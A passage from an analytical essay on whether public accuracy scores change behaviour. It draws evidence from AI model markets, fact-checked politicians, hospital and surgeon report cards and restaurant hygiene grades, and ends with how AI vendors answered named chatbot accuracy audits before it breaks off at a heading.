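The strongest case for publishing accuracy scores is that they would give people information that ordinary use doesn't. Nobody knows whether seeing a score could change beliefs as much as two weeks of experience did in the Bing experiment. To find out, researchers could adapt that experiment by asking one group of ChatGPT users to choose an assistant and asking another group to choose with accuracy scores beside the names. If the scores raised the share who switched from 1.2 to 5 per cent, about 320 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

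### Developers who pay per use

Developers face fewer of these obstacles. Many use AI models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of them through a single connection. OpenRouter publishes how much text each model processes, measured in tokens, the short fragments of words by which vendors charge. If scores affect anyone's choice of model, they should affect the choices of these developers, because they can switch so easily.

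Early data show no simple link between a model's accuracy and how much people use it. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied daily use on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. Developers used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Claude scored lower on a well-known coding benchmark (60.4 per cent without its extended reasoning mode, compared with 72.9 per cent) and cost more ($3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25). Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the benchmark did not measure, that coding tools may have worked more smoothly with it, or that developers may have been loyal to the brand.

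The launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro also shows why it is hard to tell whether a high score leads to more use. Google's model had top results on several benchmarks, and its use on OpenRouter jumped within days. But the first version there was free, which attracts users whatever the score, and had a cap on requests, which limits use. The launch also brought a burst of publicity. Because these things happened at about the same time, a graph of scores and use around a release date can't separate their effects.

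A better test would measure whether developers switch models when a model's public score changes but the model stays the same. Artificial Analysis made this possible in 2025 when it launched AA-Omniscience, which gave guess rates for models that developers were already using. GPT-5's rate was about three times as high as Claude 4.5 Haiku's. In the weeks after the launch, some developers should have moved away from the models with the highest rates if they cared about wrong answers. OpenRouter's public figures could show whether they did, but nobody seems to have checked.

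Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, followed up with a year of OpenRouter data and matched most of the use to an index that Artificial Analysis compiles from eight benchmarks. A model one point higher on the index costs about 4 per cent more, although this may partly reflect the cost of running it. Over the year, the median index score, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44. Most developers still didn't buy the best model. In December 2025 the top model scored above 0.7, but nine tokens in ten came from models that scored about 0.6 or less.

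Developers paid for higher-scoring models for some jobs than for others. Programmers used models with an average score of 0.51. For trivia, the category closest to the factual questions in a track record, the average was 0.37. That may be sensible, since a wrong quiz answer does little harm and a cheap model may know most of the answers. The low price paid for legal work is harder to explain. Developers paid an average of $0.16 per million input tokens for it, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimisation (getting a website to rank higher). The index consists of tests of science, mathematics, coding and similar skills, so these figures don't show how accurate the cheap models were on points of law.

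Most of the market also did not move to cheaper models. Open-weight models cost nearly 90 per cent less than closed ones with the same score, yet they supplied only about a quarter of tokens at the start and end of 2025. (According to the paper's introduction, their share never reached 30 per cent, but its monthly figures show a peak of 45 per cent in August.) Either the index leaves out something developers value or they distrust the cheaper models. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude Sonnet, most of its users had been using the previous one, and rivals lost hardly any users.

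OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. *AI Premium* puts its share at about 2 per cent of the world's token use, and programming makes up nearly half of its recent traffic. Download counts are no better a guide to quality. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) shows that GPT-2, a tiny model that OpenAI released in 2019, had 11.6 million downloads on Hugging Face in September 2025, compared with 3.6 million for the larger of OpenAI's two new open-weight models. Automated software tests and university courses probably account for many of GPT-2's downloads.

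### How technical people say they choose

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards. Five had barely heard of them. Seven chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues and other people they trusted, and one said this advice accounted for "90% of my usage". Those who used leaderboards did so to shorten the list of candidates, then tried a few models on their own work. Once a model was good enough, they tended to keep it for the next project. A sample of eight people from one university's circle is too small and narrow to show much about developers in general, but they are technically trained and work with these models, and the general public is unlikely to know more about leaderboards than they do.

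All eight preferred leaderboards based on human votes to those based on fixed tests. They said, among other reasons, that votes are easier to interpret and closer to how people use the models. Separately, seven of them pointed out that vendors can tune a model to do well on a fixed test. But votes measure which answer people like, and a voter who doesn't know the right answer may well pick the more fluent one. Seven of the eight wanted leaderboards to show cost. Some also asked for hallucination rates, so there is at least some demand for the number a track record would provide.

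People now commonly try out models on their own work, a practice known as "vibe-testing". *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) surveyed people about it and collected examples from blogs, forums and video reviews. Respondents said that benchmarks miss how well a model suits their way of working, how it handles vague requests, and whether its answers are clear and stable. When the researchers adapted the test questions and the marking to a particular user, the preferred model sometimes changed, which is a fair reason to doubt a general ranking. But vibe-testing is poor at finding rare errors, because a model that makes them can easily answer 20 questions correctly by luck.

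There are also statistical reasons to distrust the top position on a leaderboard. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that scores near the top tend to be too high, because models get there partly through luck with the questions. Suppose ten models are each right 80 per cent of the time, make unrelated mistakes, and take a test of 100 questions. The winner will typically score about 86. A developer who switches to it from one of the others because of that score will gain no accuracy, and may trust the next leaderboard less.

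### Organisations that buy for their staff

Companies rarely replace one AI vendor with another. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites an industry survey in which 11 per cent of corporate teams had changed vendors in the past year, while 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from a vendor they already used. Yet Anthropic's share of corporate AI spending rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 40 per cent in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27 per cent.

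Both can be true because companies add vendors as their budgets grow. For example, a firm that spends $4.5 million a year with OpenAI and then adds $2.5 million with Anthropic hasn't switched vendors, but Anthropic now gets 36 per cent of its spending. An accuracy record would therefore be most likely to influence a firm's choice when it is adding a vendor, since few firms drop one they already have. Firms may not divide the work evenly afterwards. On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, Demirer and colleagues found that most firms using several models put more than 90 per cent of their use on one.

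Switching AI vendors is expensive. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists what a customer would have to rebuild, including saved conversations, the connections between AI tools and company software, and the permissions attached to them. It also cites an estimate that moving more work to open-weight models would be worth about $25 billion a year to the world economy. Buyers who pass up gains that large are unlikely to switch for a two-point gain in accuracy, though they might for a large difference on a task that matters to them.

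Some firms let software choose the AI system. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* describes RouteLLM, a router that sends easier questions to a cheaper model and cut costs by 85 per cent on one benchmark. RouteLLM is trained on which answers people preferred, so it has the same weakness as leaderboards based on votes. A router trained on accuracy scores would avoid this.

No one seems to have counted how many tenders or contracts for AI systems ask for an error rate. The best evidence on what buyers want comes from the City of Amsterdam, where Samson, Gornishka and colleagues interviewed 18 city staff, from data scientists to policymakers, about how they select models (*From Values to Benchmarks*, 2026). Even the technical staff found leaderboards hard to use and could not tell what a benchmark score meant for their own project. They also said that raw scores would tempt them to take the top model,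 although another might do the job equally well and suit the city's other aims better. If buyers like these follow scores too closely, small differences due to chance could decide large contracts.

Five of the seven experts who completed a questionnaire gave factuality the highest possible rating, and the 429 users of the city's internal chatbot who answered a similar survey ranked quality and factuality first by a wide margin. The experts also said they would accept a model that failed to answer as long as it was honest about its limits. Samson and colleagues therefore rated more than 30 models separately for factuality and honesty, and found that a model could score well on factuality without scoring well on honesty. A buyer who saw only the factuality score could end up with a model that guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

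The city now publishes the results as coloured ratings from one to five, alongside cost, energy use and social bias. A five-step scale hides small differences that may be due to luck, and *SOTA or Luck?* similarly recommends grouping models into tiers when their ranks are uncertain. But the scale can also exaggerate small differences when two nearly identical models fall on either side of a boundary. The ratings cover models on Dutch-language tests, not the finished assistants that staff use, so an Amsterdam team choosing a chatbot for questions about benefits would still have to test it on those questions.

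## Does public scoring improve those who are scored?

Few people choose an AI system by its accuracy score, so a public record may have to work mainly by changing what vendors do. Researchers know much more about how politicians respond to fact-checks, hospitals to report cards and restaurants to hygiene grades than about how AI vendors respond to scores. Economists also have a theory of how a source behaves when nobody can check it.

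### Why an unchecked source tells people what they expect

Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro set out the theory in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). Readers cannot directly observe a newspaper's quality, so they judge it by its reports. A report that fits what they already believe makes the newspaper look well informed. A newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy therefore has a reason to slant its reports towards those beliefs, even if it has no politics of its own and its readers want only the truth.

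Suppose readers think there is a 70 per cent chance that crime is rising and a 30 per cent chance that it is falling, and that their newspaper is equally likely to be excellent or ordinary. An excellent paper always finds the truth and prints it. An ordinary paper's reporters reach the right answer 75 per cent of the time. If an ordinary paper prints whatever its reporters find, it will print "rising" in 60 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25).

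| What the paper prints | How often an excellent paper prints it | How often an honest ordinary paper prints it | Chance that the paper is excellent, to a reader who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Crime is rising" | 70% | 60% | 0.7/(0.7 + 0.6) = 54% |
| "Crime is falling" | 30% | 40% | 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4) = 43% |

An ordinary paper whose reporters find that crime is falling therefore loses 11 points of reputation by printing the finding, even though its evidence makes a fall slightly more likely than a rise (56 per cent). Printing "rising" instead looks better, but readers who understand this incentive will trust "rising" a little less, which limits the slant. The paper stops gaining once it prints "rising" in place of a quarter of its "falling" findings. It then prints "falling" 30 per cent of the time, as often as an excellent paper does, so readers learn nothing about its quality from either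 report. When crime really is falling, the ordinary paper now reports the fall only 56 per cent of the time instead of 75.

A paper has less reason to misreport its finding if official figures later settle the question and readers see them. An excellent paper is never wrong, so a single mistake shows that a paper is ordinary, while a correct report raises the chance that it is excellent to 1/(1 + 0.75), or 57 per cent. If the paper prints its "falling" finding, it has a 56 per cent chance of being right and an expected reputation of 32 per cent. If it prints "rising", it has a 44 per cent chance of being right and an expected reputation of 25 per cent, seven points lower.

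When readers learn the truth only some of the time, the paper weighs those seven points against the 11 it would gain from slanting an unchecked report. In this example, it suppresses about 16 per cent of its "falling" findings if readers learn the truth 30 per cent of the time, and none if they learn it at least 61 per cent of the time. A public track record would make readers more likely to learn the truth.

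The theory assumes that a source cares whether its audience thinks it is accurate, and that the audience sees the check. Both assumptions are uncertain, given how few people have looked up the records of pundits and politicians. The example also limits the newspaper to two possible reports, while a real source can say something too vague to check.

### Politicians who expect a fact-check

Voters rarely abandon a politician over a bad fact-check, although a summary of many bad ratings does some damage. Politicians may still fear a bad rating. *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2014) reports a 2012 experiment that tested whether reminding them of the risk would make them more careful. Nyhan and Reifler randomly divided 1,169 state legislators into three groups, in nine American states where PolitiFact had a local partner.

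One group of politicians received three letters before the November elections, warning that a fact-checker was working in their state and that a bad rating could damage their reputation and chances of re-election. The letters included examples of PolitiFact's lowest rating, "pants on fire". A second group received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, and a third group received nothing.

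Between late August and election day, PolitiFact or a news article questioned the accuracy of five legislators in the warned group (1.3 per cent) and 22 in the other two groups combined (2.8 per cent). The neutral letters made no clear difference, so being watched by researchers does not explain the warned group's lower rate. The warning seems to have annoyed legislators, as only 21 per cent returned the postcard acknowledging it, compared with 34 per cent of those who got the neutral letter.

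The counts are small. The other two groups together were twice the size of the warned group, and if the letters had no effect, the warned group would do this much better by chance about one time in 15. Public criticism is also a poor measure of false statements, because hardly anyone fact-checks state legislators. PolitiFact rated only 26 of the 1,169 during the experiment. The warned legislators got about as much news coverage as the others and had about as many pages on their websites, so the letters did not silence them. But Nyhan and Reifler could not tell whether the warned legislators had made fewer false claims or only fewer claims specific enough to check.

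Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, were able to study this because they collected all the public statements by 55 mid-ranking members of the Italian parliament that Italy's main news agencies carried over 16 weeks in 2021. Fact-checkers at Pagella Politica, Italy's leading fact-checking organisation, identified which of the checkable statements were incorrect.

Each week for ten weeks, the researchers randomly picked one politician from those who had said something incorrect the week before, and then randomly picked one of that person's incorrect statements. Pagella Politica published a fact-check of it on Monday and tagged the politician on Twitter. An online video advertised each fact-check in the streets around parliament so that other politicians would know about it.

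The ten politicians had averaged 0.67 incorrect statements a week. After the fact-check, they made 0.38 fewer, relative to the change among politicians whom Pagella Politica had not checked. The fall was about a quarter of a standard deviation and lasted up to eight weeks.

Some of the improvement would have happened anyway, because the researchers picked only from politicians who had just had a bad week, and a bad week is usually followed by a better one. To measure this, Mattozzi and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,100 times as if someone else in the same week's pool had been fact-checked. Those politicians also improved, but by less than half as much on average, and no repetition produced a fall as large as the real one. When the researchers compared the ten fact-checked politicians only with others in the pool, the estimated fall shrank to 0.27 statements a week.

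The experiment fact-checked only ten politicians, and nine of them belonged to populist parties, compared with just over half of the others. A pilot and an observational study brought the number of fact-checked politicians to 20 and gave similar results. As in the American letter study, all the politicians compared knew that a fact-checker existed. The experiment therefore measures the effect of one more fact-check, and politicians in a country with no fact-checkers might change more when the first one arrives.

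### What replaced the false statements

The Italian politicians did not replace their false statements with true ones. They made about as many correct statements as before (0.04 fewer a week). They seem to have made about 6.5 fewer statements a week overall, out of 52, though the margin of error just includes zero. A larger share of what they said was impossible to verify.

The people being scored could easily be vague. The researchers collected 62,918 statements across the experiment, the pilot and the observational study, and 2,257 of them, fewer than 4 per cent, made a claim that a fact-checker could test. About one in five of those (448) were incorrect, a much lower share than American fact-checkers find among the claims they choose to rate.

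A public track record would have shown the ten politicians becoming more accurate, even though they made no more correct statements than before. Before the fact-checks, they made 1.07 correct and 0.67 incorrect statements a week, so about 62 per cent of their checkable statements were correct. If the estimated changes are taken at face value, they then made 1.03 correct and 0.29 incorrect statements a week, which raised the share to 78 per cent.

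Voters may still have benefited, since hearing nothing about unemployment is better than believing a false figure. But a politician who replaces a false crime figure with "our cities are out of control" may leave the same impression with a statement that fact-checkers cannot correct. Mattozzi and colleagues say the benefit depends on whether vague statements persuade people less than false ones, which their experiment did not test.

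It is not clear what the politicians feared. *Fact-Checking Politicians* (Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio, 2022), the earlier version of the study, notes that few voters follow Pagella Politica. Politicians elected in single-member districts, where voters can more easily punish one person, responded only slightly more than those elected from party lists. Party colleagues of the fact-checked politicians could have seen the same advertisements but did not change, so the fact-checks did not work just by reminding politicians that someone was checking.

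The researchers' best guess is that each new bad rating harms a politician more than the last, whether in self-respect or in standing with voters, party leaders or future employers. They note that politicians with a bad rating in the previous year reacted more strongly (0.36 of a standard deviation) than the others (0.22). Only two of the ten politicians had such a rating, so this comparison is weak evidence.

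### Patients who ignored the ratings

Pennsylvania has published each hospital's and surgeon's death rates after heart bypass operations since 1992, adjusted for how ill the patients were. In 1998 Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein reported a survey of 474 people who had recently had the operation there. Only 12 per cent had known about the state's guide before surgery. Fewer than one in a hundred knew the correct rating of their surgeon or hospital and said it had influenced their choice.

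More than half of the patients surveyed said they would probably or definitely change surgeons if they learned that theirs had a higher death rate than expected. But Relias Media's *How many patients really use quality report cards?* quotes the researchers' conclusion that publication had "virtually no direct impact" on which hospital or surgeon patients chose.

Li, Chou and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the Impact of Online Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice*, studied bypass operations in Pennsylvania from 2008 to 2017, focusing on patients whose insurance left them relatively free to choose. A good rating from the state still had no detectable effect on which surgeon these patients chose. They did prefer a surgeon with four or more stars on Vitals, a website where patients review doctors, to one with fewer, by about as much as they preferred a hospital 1.1 miles closer to home.

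*Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* compared the online ratings of heart surgeons in five states, including Pennsylvania, with their patients' risk-adjusted death rates. The correlation was −0.06, not statistically distinguishable from zero. The average rating was 4.4 out of 5, and the median surgeon had only four reviews. Patients paid some attention to these ratings, which were almost no help in judging their chances of dying, and ignored the score designed to measure those chances.

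Ignoring a rating can be sensible in an emergency. *The effect of public reporting of acute myocardial infarction on the choice of hospital* reports a survey of 494 people in South Korea, 61 per cent of whom knew little or nothing about the government's public ratings of heart attack care. Asked where they would go with a heart attack, 63 per cent chose a nearby hospital and 10 per cent chose one with a good rating. Fast treatment is important in a heart attack, so many of those who chose a nearby hospital may have chosen well.

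### Hospitals that acted on them

Hospitals take more notice of their scores than patients do. In a Wisconsin experiment, an employers' group published ratings for some hospitals, while others received private ratings or none. Within two years of publication, nearly all the publicly rated hospitals with poor obstetric results had improved, with no shift in market share.

Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, surveyed the hospitals nine months after the ratings came out. Publicly scored hospitals reported taking an average of 3.4 out of seven measures to improve obstetric care, compared with 2.5 for those with private ratings and 2.0 for those with none. For heart care, the averages were 2.5, 1.5 and 1.4 out of four. The three groups put similar effort into areas the report did not cover, such as pain control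 and preventing falls, so the publicly scored hospitals were not just keener on improvement in general.

Staff at the publicly scored hospitals also had the lowest opinion of the report, rating the validity of its data at 2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.6 among staff at hospitals with private ratings. Staff at hospitals with the worst obstetric scores were the most dismissive. A hospital or vendor that publicly attacks its score may therefore still be working hard to raise it.

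The measures seem to have helped. In the two-year follow-up, Hibbard and colleagues found that publicly scored hospitals whose obstetric results improved had been taking an average of 5.7 of the seven measures, while those whose results did not change had been taking 2.6.

How much of this improvement came from the publicity is less certain. When the researchers gave more weight to larger hospitals, hospitals with private ratings improved as much as those with public ones, and both improved more than hospitals with no ratings. The public group's average fell mainly because one large hospital got worse. Without that hospital, the public group again improved more than the private group, but this is weak evidence because the researchers excluded the hospital after seeing the results. Hospitals may therefore improve partly because they receive ratings, even private ones.

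The Wisconsin report also had advantages that many other reports lack. It listed hospitals from best to worst and marked the top group in colour. The local newspaper carried it, and employers sent it to their staff's homes. It also found large differences between hospitals in obstetrics and heart care, which gave people something to discuss. Most people who saw the report had discussed it with others or planned to, so it could damage a hospital's reputation even if no patients changed hospitals.

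Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley (2003) examined 11 communities where a group of employers had scored the local hospitals. Some of the reports prompted improvement, but others had less effect because the hospitals and employers disagreed about what to measure, how to measure it and whether to publish the results.

### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

New York began publishing death rates after bypass surgery in December 1990. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which the risk-adjusted death rate fell from 4.17 per cent in 1989 to 2.45 per cent in 1992, with improvement at good, middling and poor hospitals. But the review finds that the evidence as a whole is mixed and points to modest gains.

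The death rate among a surgeon's patients can fall because the surgeon operates better or because the sickest patients no longer get an operation. Risk adjustment is meant to prevent the second by comparing the number of deaths among each surgeon's patients with the number expected from their ages and illnesses. But it can use only what is in the records, and a surgeon who examines a patient often knows more.

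Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 patients. Eighty are fairly healthy, and one of them dies. The other 20 are very ill, and two of them die. The state's formula accounts for only part of the extra risk and expects one death in each group, so the surgeon has three deaths against an expected two and looks 50 per cent worse than average. If the surgeon turns the 20 away, the score improves to one death against an expected one. But if four of those 20 then die without the operation, five of the original 100 patients have died instead of three.

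Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, used Medicare records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994 to compare New York and Pennsylvania, which had public report cards, with states that did not. They measured how ill patients already were by hospital spending on each one in the year before admission.

| Change in previous year's hospital spending, 1990 to 1994 | New York and Pennsylvania | Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | All other states |
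|---|---|---|---|
| All heart attack patients | +8.5% | +8.6% | +9.4% |
| Patients who had a bypass | −7.0% | −1.6% | +0.1% |

The average severity of illness among heart attack patients, who are taken to hospital before a surgeon can turn them down, changed in much the same way everywhere. But in the two states with report cards, the patients who got a bypass were healthier before surgery than earlier patients had been. After adjusting for other differences, Dranove and colleagues found that bypass patients there were about 4 to 5 per cent less ill than the trend elsewhere would suggest.

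The share of heart attack patients in the two states who got a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13 per cent, and all of the increase went to patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Angioplasty, a less invasive way to open a blocked artery, became less common, and patients waited longer for treatment. Costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially among the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that, at least in the short run, the report cards had done more harm than good.

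Doctors had said much the same in an earlier survey by Schneider and Epstein, in which 63 per cent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for a bypass, and 59 per cent of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

One clear benefit of the report cards was that more of the severely ill heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which probably treated them better. Few patients knew the ratings, so their doctors may have used them to decide where to send people. The records end in 1994, and surgeons may have responded better with more time to improve.

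The earlier study that found a 41 per cent fall in deaths counted only patients who had the operation. Dranove and colleagues counted everyone who had a heart attack, including those surgeons turned down. The two results are compatible, but counting everyone is the better guide to whether patients benefited.

### The Los Angeles restaurant grades

Restaurant hygiene grades are perhaps the most famous success of public scoring. The usual evidence is a 2003 study by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, which compared Los Angeles County with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, before and after the county introduced the grades. It estimated that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20 per cent. Jin and Leslie argued that diners moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall, so the restaurants themselves must have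 become cleaner.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, 2019) used more complete hospital data, along with cases of illness that doctors must report by law, and found that they did not support the claim that restaurant grades had reduced illness in Los Angeles. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades were introduced. As the outbreak faded, illness fell in Los Angeles and in the same way in other southern counties that had not changed their grading.

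An outbreak can easily produce such a result. If a county normally has 100 admissions a year and an outbreak raises that to 125, admissions fall by 20 per cent when they return to normal, even if kitchens are no cleaner. Comparing the county with all of California does not solve the problem if the outbreak was mostly in the south.

The grades may still have led restaurants to clean up, but in ways that prevented too few illnesses for the reanalysis to detect. The remaining evidence on hygiene comes mainly from inspection scores, which could rise without any cleaning. An A required 90 points out of 100, and an inspector who would previously have given a kitchen 88 might overlook a couple of faults because a B in the window could cost the owner money. Hospital admissions for salmonella were the most convincing measure in the original study because neither restaurants nor inspectors could manipulate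 them.

### When a score is hard to satisfy without improving

People who are scored can react even when the public does not. In Pennsylvania, surgeons were turning away sick patients within a few years of the bypass ratings, while patients' choices showed no clear response even after 25 years. Italian politicians changed what they said although few voters followed the fact-checker. The surgeons and politicians probably cared what their colleagues and employers would think, and a score can affect that without reaching most of the public.

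Politicians reacted to scores that named them. In Italy, a fact-check of one politician had no detectable effect on others in the same party, chamber or parliamentary committee. An industry-wide average is even less personal. When NewsGuard published only the average score of ten chatbots, each vendor could reasonably assume that its own chatbot was not the problem.

Publishing scores by name, when reputations are at stake, is enough to make people react but not necessarily improve. Some surgeons in New York protected their published scores by choosing their patients. Hospitals in Wisconsin responded to theirs by improving care, perhaps partly because a maternity ward has less choice about whom it admits. Most bypass operations are planned, so a surgeon has time to decline a patient, while most women in labour go to their local hospital. A maternity ward's score is therefore harder to manipulate,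 though a hospital could still send difficult pregnancies elsewhere.

The harm from avoiding a score depends on what alternatives the affected people have. A voter loses nothing by no longer hearing a false statistic, and a user whose chatbot admits that it doesn't know can look the answer up, but a patient may have nowhere else to go if every good surgeon refuses to operate.

Record-keepers can reveal avoidance by counting what the scored person leaves out. A surgeon can lower the death rate among bypass patients by refusing the sickest, but those patients still count in the death rate among all heart attack patients in the area. Pennsylvania later published results for heart attack patients as well. In the Italian study, counting the checkable statements each politician made per week would have served the same purpose. For a system that answers questions, record-keepers can count the questions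 it declines.

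## How have AI vendors responded to being scored?

Testers have published named accuracy scores for AI systems since at least early 2024. Some vendors ignored the scores, some disputed the method, and a few changed the answers that testers had complained about. Any wider improvement is hard to attribute to the scores, because vendors replace their models every few months anyway.

### Naming the chatbots

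NewsGuard withheld the chatbots' names for the first year of its monthly test. When it published them in September 2025, its chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, said in a press release that it had done so "to encourage collaboration with the platforms", but that the stakes were now too high. Any collaboration during that year isn't visible in the results, since the average rate of false claims nearly doubled.

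The company also said it now had enough data on each product to draw conclusions. A year of tests had given it about 360 replies per chatbot, enough to measure a 40 per cent rate to within about five points. But the named scores came from two separate months, each with 30 replies per chatbot and a margin of about 17 points. A vendor with a bad score could fairly have attributed part of it to chance.

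None of the ten companies responded when NewsGuard asked for comment, according to Axios. Desmarais, who wrote *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* for Euronews, also got no immediate reply. Mistral had commented on an earlier audit, in which its Le Chat repeated false claims about France and the Macrons 58 per cent of the time in English and 31 per cent in French. The company attributed the problem to a difference between assistants connected to web search and those that are not.

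Nobody outside NewsGuard can easily tell whether the named vendors' scores improved afterwards. The public page for NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives only an average for January, which was within the range of earlier rounds.

In July 2026, NewsGuard put 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six popular chatbots for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three quarters of the time. NewsGuard had scored all six by name in August 2025, when the five other than Grok debunked an average of 71 per cent. The new test should have been easier, because it left out the earlier test's prompts that imitate a propagandist. So the chatbots show little sign of having improved much in the ten months after NewsGuard named them, although the comparison is rough because the claims were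 different and NPR used its own marking rules.

NewsGuard is also a supplier to the companies it scores. On its page about the monitor, it offers AI companies custom testing and access to its database of false claims. A vendor could therefore respond to a bad score by hiring NewsGuard. That might well improve the vendor's products, but selling these services gives NewsGuard a commercial interest in the problem being large and in keeping vendors' goodwill.

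### The broadcasters' audits

The BBC is one of the few testers to have scored the same assistants twice with similar methods. It published its first results in February 2025 and took part in the larger study with the EBU in late May and early June. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's tests with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51 to 37 per cent, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

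Chance probably doesn't explain the fall. The BBC would have had about 120 answers in the second round, from 30 core questions put to four assistants, so the 37 per cent figure has a margin of error of about nine points. The assistants also didn't improve by declining more questions, since they declined 3 per cent in the first round and 0.5 per cent in the second, which covered all 22 broadcasters.

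Vendors had under four months to act on the first results, so it is not clear from the timing that the audit prompted any changes. Their public responses were mostly general. In a February 2025 statement to the BBC, quoted by DW, OpenAI said that ChatGPT helps people find good journalism through "summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution", but did not mention errors. When the second study came out that October, Reuters reported little new comment, but noted that Perplexity's website claimed 93.9 per cent accuracy for one of its research modes. That figure came from a benchmark of short factual questions, whereas the broadcasters had asked about tariffs, wars and elections.

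The EBU (2025) concluded that AI developers "have not prioritized this issue". It asked them to publish their own results regularly, by language and market, and supplied a checklist of what a good news answer contains. It also said that it wanted to continue the tests on a rolling basis, and that its members were pressing European and national regulators to enforce existing laws. The appeal to regulators suggests that the broadcasters did not think publishing the scores was enough.

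### "That isn't the product people use"

Vendors' most common objection is that the tester used the developer interface instead of the app. In February 2024, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that about half the answers from leading models to voters' questions were inaccurate. One of Meta's models said that Californians could vote by text message. Meta called the test "meaningless" because it used the developer interface. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI said it would "keep evolving our approach" but gave no specifics, while Anthropic promised a product change to direct people to accurate voting information.

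Full Fact heard the same objection in 2026, when it published 39 errors that chatbots had made about claims its reporters were checking. OpenAI told Full Fact that the developer interface does not give the typical ChatGPT experience, and that the reporters had sent links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos themselves. A model that cannot open a link has only the wording of the question to go on, but the model sometimes described a picture in detail instead of replying that it couldn't see one.

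Google complained that Full Fact had used out-of-date Gemini models, which is partly right. Full Fact lists 33 claims that at least one chatbot got wrong before the fact-check was published. One or more of the three Gemini models erred on 21 of them, but on 14 of those only the two older models were wrong. The newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got the other seven wrong, and it described a religious procession in Poland as a protest in Southampton.

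Google also said its chatbot "consistently debunked" the same claims when it tried them on the Gemini website. By then Full Fact had published its articles, which chatbots often cite. NewsGuard warns anyone who repeats its tests weeks later to expect different answers, because by then debunks have appeared online and vendors have adjusted their models. Google's retest therefore doesn't show what Gemini would have told someone on the day the picture was spreading.

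The argument came up again just before the American midterm elections. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 per cent of their answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated. Claude gave such answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

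Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. This is plausible if the safeguards are part of the app, as a notice sending voters to an official source would be. But the nonprofit said it got comparable results from the web version. Microsoft did not dispute the score in its reply and said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Nobody seems to have published a retest of either chatbot since.

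The objection has some merit, because the same model can behave very differently depending on how it is accessed. Evaluators can easily address it by running a sample of the same questions through the app. The vendors that raised the objection could have done this themselves and published the results with the questions and the date, but they offered only a statement.

### Fixing the answers that the tester found

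The NPR test of July 2026 produced the clearest case of a vendor changing its system because of a score. NPR tested the AI summaries above search results as well as chatbots. Google's summaries debunked the false stories most of the time, while Microsoft Bing's usually failed to. NPR sent Microsoft some of the failed queries, and Bing stopped showing summaries for those queries.

Withholding the summaries that failed would raise Bing's score in a repeat of the test, even if the remaining summaries were no better. Suppose Bing had shown summaries for 14 of the 30 queries and debunked the false story in five, a rate of 36 per cent. If it then withheld the other nine summaries, the rate would be 100 per cent, with the same five good answers. People who type those nine queries may still be better off seeing ordinary links, because NPR found that the links left a false story unchallenged less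 often than the AI summaries did. But withholding those summaries would not improve Bing's answers about new false stories.

Google disputed the method and said it had already updated some of the responses. Its spokesperson argued that the queries were "rare" and that many of the failed answers contained useful context and links. Meta AI gave an answer of this kind when asked about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR counted this as a failure because the opening affirmed the story. Google's argument is weaker for its own search summaries, since NPR found that they seldom mixed falsehoods with useful caveats.

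The other companies replied in general terms. OpenAI pointed to its published rules for how its models should behave, Meta described its safety training, and Anthropic said it welcomed independent feedback. SpaceXAI, the current name of the company behind Grok, did not respond. Anthropic's statement did not address the most useful finding about Claude, that sites aligned with the three governments appeared more often among the sources for its failed answers than for its successful ones.

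A tester can withhold some questions to find out whether a vendor has made a general improvement. If answers improve on the questions the vendor has seen but not on similar ones it hasn't, the vendor has only fixed its answers to the test questions.

### Would the answers have improved anyway?

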